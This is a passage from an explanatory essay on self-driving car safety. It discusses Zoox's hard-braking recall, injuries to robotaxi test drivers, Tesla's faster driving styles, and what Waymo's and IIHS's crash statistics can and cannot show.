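NHTSA opened an investigation that May and examined Zoox's records of hard braking. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes motorcyclists. In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2025), although it had finished updating all of them the previous November. Zoox acknowledged in its recall notice that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

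Zoox argued in meetings with NHTSA that neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were rare and the harm was not severe. It also reported that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 or had ever occurred in its driverless robotaxis. It recalled the software voluntarily "in light of NHTSA's position".

Zoox's defence multiplies a small probability by a modest harm, as the pH calculation does. It is flawed because a small expected harm is acceptable only if avoiding it would be worse, and Zoox could remove the problem with a software update. Even a small risk was therefore worth removing, provided that the new software still braked in time for real cyclists, which four collisions are too few to show.

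### Injuries to test drivers

Hard braking can also injure people inside the car, even without a collision. In 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch examined injury records that employers had submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. It found 16 injuries among Waymo's test drivers and up to eight among Zoox's in 2024 and 2025. These included whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden manoeuvres, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Aggressive braking caused most of the 11 injuries reported for 2025 by Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo.

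One driver in Phoenix missed 157 days of work after the car braked for no apparent reason, and another driver missed 175 days. The official injury grades may understate such harm, since a neck injury can keep someone off work for five months and still count as minor.

SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. The drivers said this could happen at almost any speed when the system detected something incorrectly. Their accounts suggest that fixing the two problems in the recall did not end unnecessary hard braking. They do not contradict Zoox's assurance to NHTSA, which covered only those two problems.

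We cannot tell from these records how dangerous the job is. To calculate an injury rate, we would need to know how many hours the drivers worked or how many hard stops they went through. The drivers probably also experience more hard stops than passengers do, because companies have them test unfinished software. Some of the stops may also have been right, since braking sharply for a child can be the better choice even if it injures the driver.

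### Tesla lets the driver choose

Tesla lets its customers make part of the tradeoff between safety and speed. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which requires a human driver to watch the road, offers several driving styles. In October 2025, the company released one called "Mad Max", which it described as driving faster and changing lanes more often than the "Hurry" style. NHTSA said that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

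If choosing a faster style worked like lowering H from 100 million seconds to 10 million, a driver on the 100-metre street would save about 7 seconds, and the expected number of injuries would more than quadruple. Tesla's styles may work quite differently, but any style that saves time by driving faster or leaving less room also raises the risk of injury.

The driver gets all of the time saved, while pedestrians and other road users bear much of the risk and have no say in the setting. Holding the driver responsible gives them a reason to supervise the car carefully, but people are bad at watching a machine that usually works, as the Tempe crash showed. Assigning responsibility after a crash also does not settle how aggressive a driving style the company should be allowed to offer.

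### Waymo's crash rates

Investigations explain how a crash happened but don't measure how often crashes happen. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the crash and mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate. By its own count, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

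The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read hundreds of crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The table compares Waymo's figures with those in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo | IIHS |
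|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not separately compared here |
| Crashes that people would typically report to police | Not separately compared here | 68% fewer |

The two estimates for injury crashes are very close, even though the methods differ. Waymo increases the human crash rate to allow for injury crashes that drivers never report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the research paper behind the IIHS figures, instead leaves out Waymo's most minor crashes. Choosing which crashes to exclude requires judgment, so at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. Their analysis is not fully independent because they used Waymo's mileage figures and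 the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

The average also hides differences between cities. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few crashes.

Waymo's smallest improvement is in the type of crash that hard braking can cause. Waymo reports 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the back of another, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. It reports 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

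Teoh and colleagues separate front-to-rear crashes by whether the car hit another vehicle or was hit, and they include crashes that caused only damage as well as those that injured people. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often than human-driven cars. Hard braking could explain part of the gap between these reductions. We would expect some gap anyway, because even a car that brakes perfectly can't stop an inattentive driver from hitting it.

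These rates leave out some injuries from braking. Waymo's comparison includes only miles without a human driver, so it excludes injuries to test drivers. It also counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo vehicle, so it can omit a passenger who hurts their neck in a sudden stop or a motorcyclist who falls while swerving to avoid the car. A company that judged its braking by these rates alone could therefore make its cars brake more and more readily without seeing all the injuries this causes.

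### What individual cases cannot show

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's automated test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. That count alone doesn't establish that Uber was right to worry about unnecessary braking, because cars also get hit from behind while waiting at traffic lights. To know whether 25 was unusually high, we would need the test cars' mileage and a comparable figure for human drivers.

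Zoox has the same problem. IIHS identified 10 crashes involving its vehicles that people would probably have reported to police, compared with 89 for Waymo, including those with test drivers. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and Zoox does not publish its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can tell from these numbers which fleet is safer.

A crash rate based on few crashes is unreliable, even when the mileage is known. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crash once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate uses about 800,000 miles, which implies only 14 crashes, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about four. The comparison also depends on whether both figures include minor bumps. Teoh and colleagues judged that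 22% of the reported crashes in their sample were serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police.

Reading individual reports is more useful for working out who could have prevented a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. This supports the company's claim that other drivers cause most of its crashes. The finding is weaker evidence about unnecessary braking, because a driver who follows too closely may be legally at fault even if the car ahead had no reason to stop.

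Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers, even over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If human drivers average about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have about a 7% chance of having none. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we do not yet know. That caution is reasonable for deaths, but the evidence on injuries is much stronger.

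Uber's record in Tempe before the crash was weak evidence that its cars were safe for pedestrians. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of its earlier incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. But if the chance of hitting one had been 1 in 17,000 per trip, the fleet would still have had about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 trips without doing so. At that rate, a fleet making a million trips a day would hit about 60 pedestrians a day.
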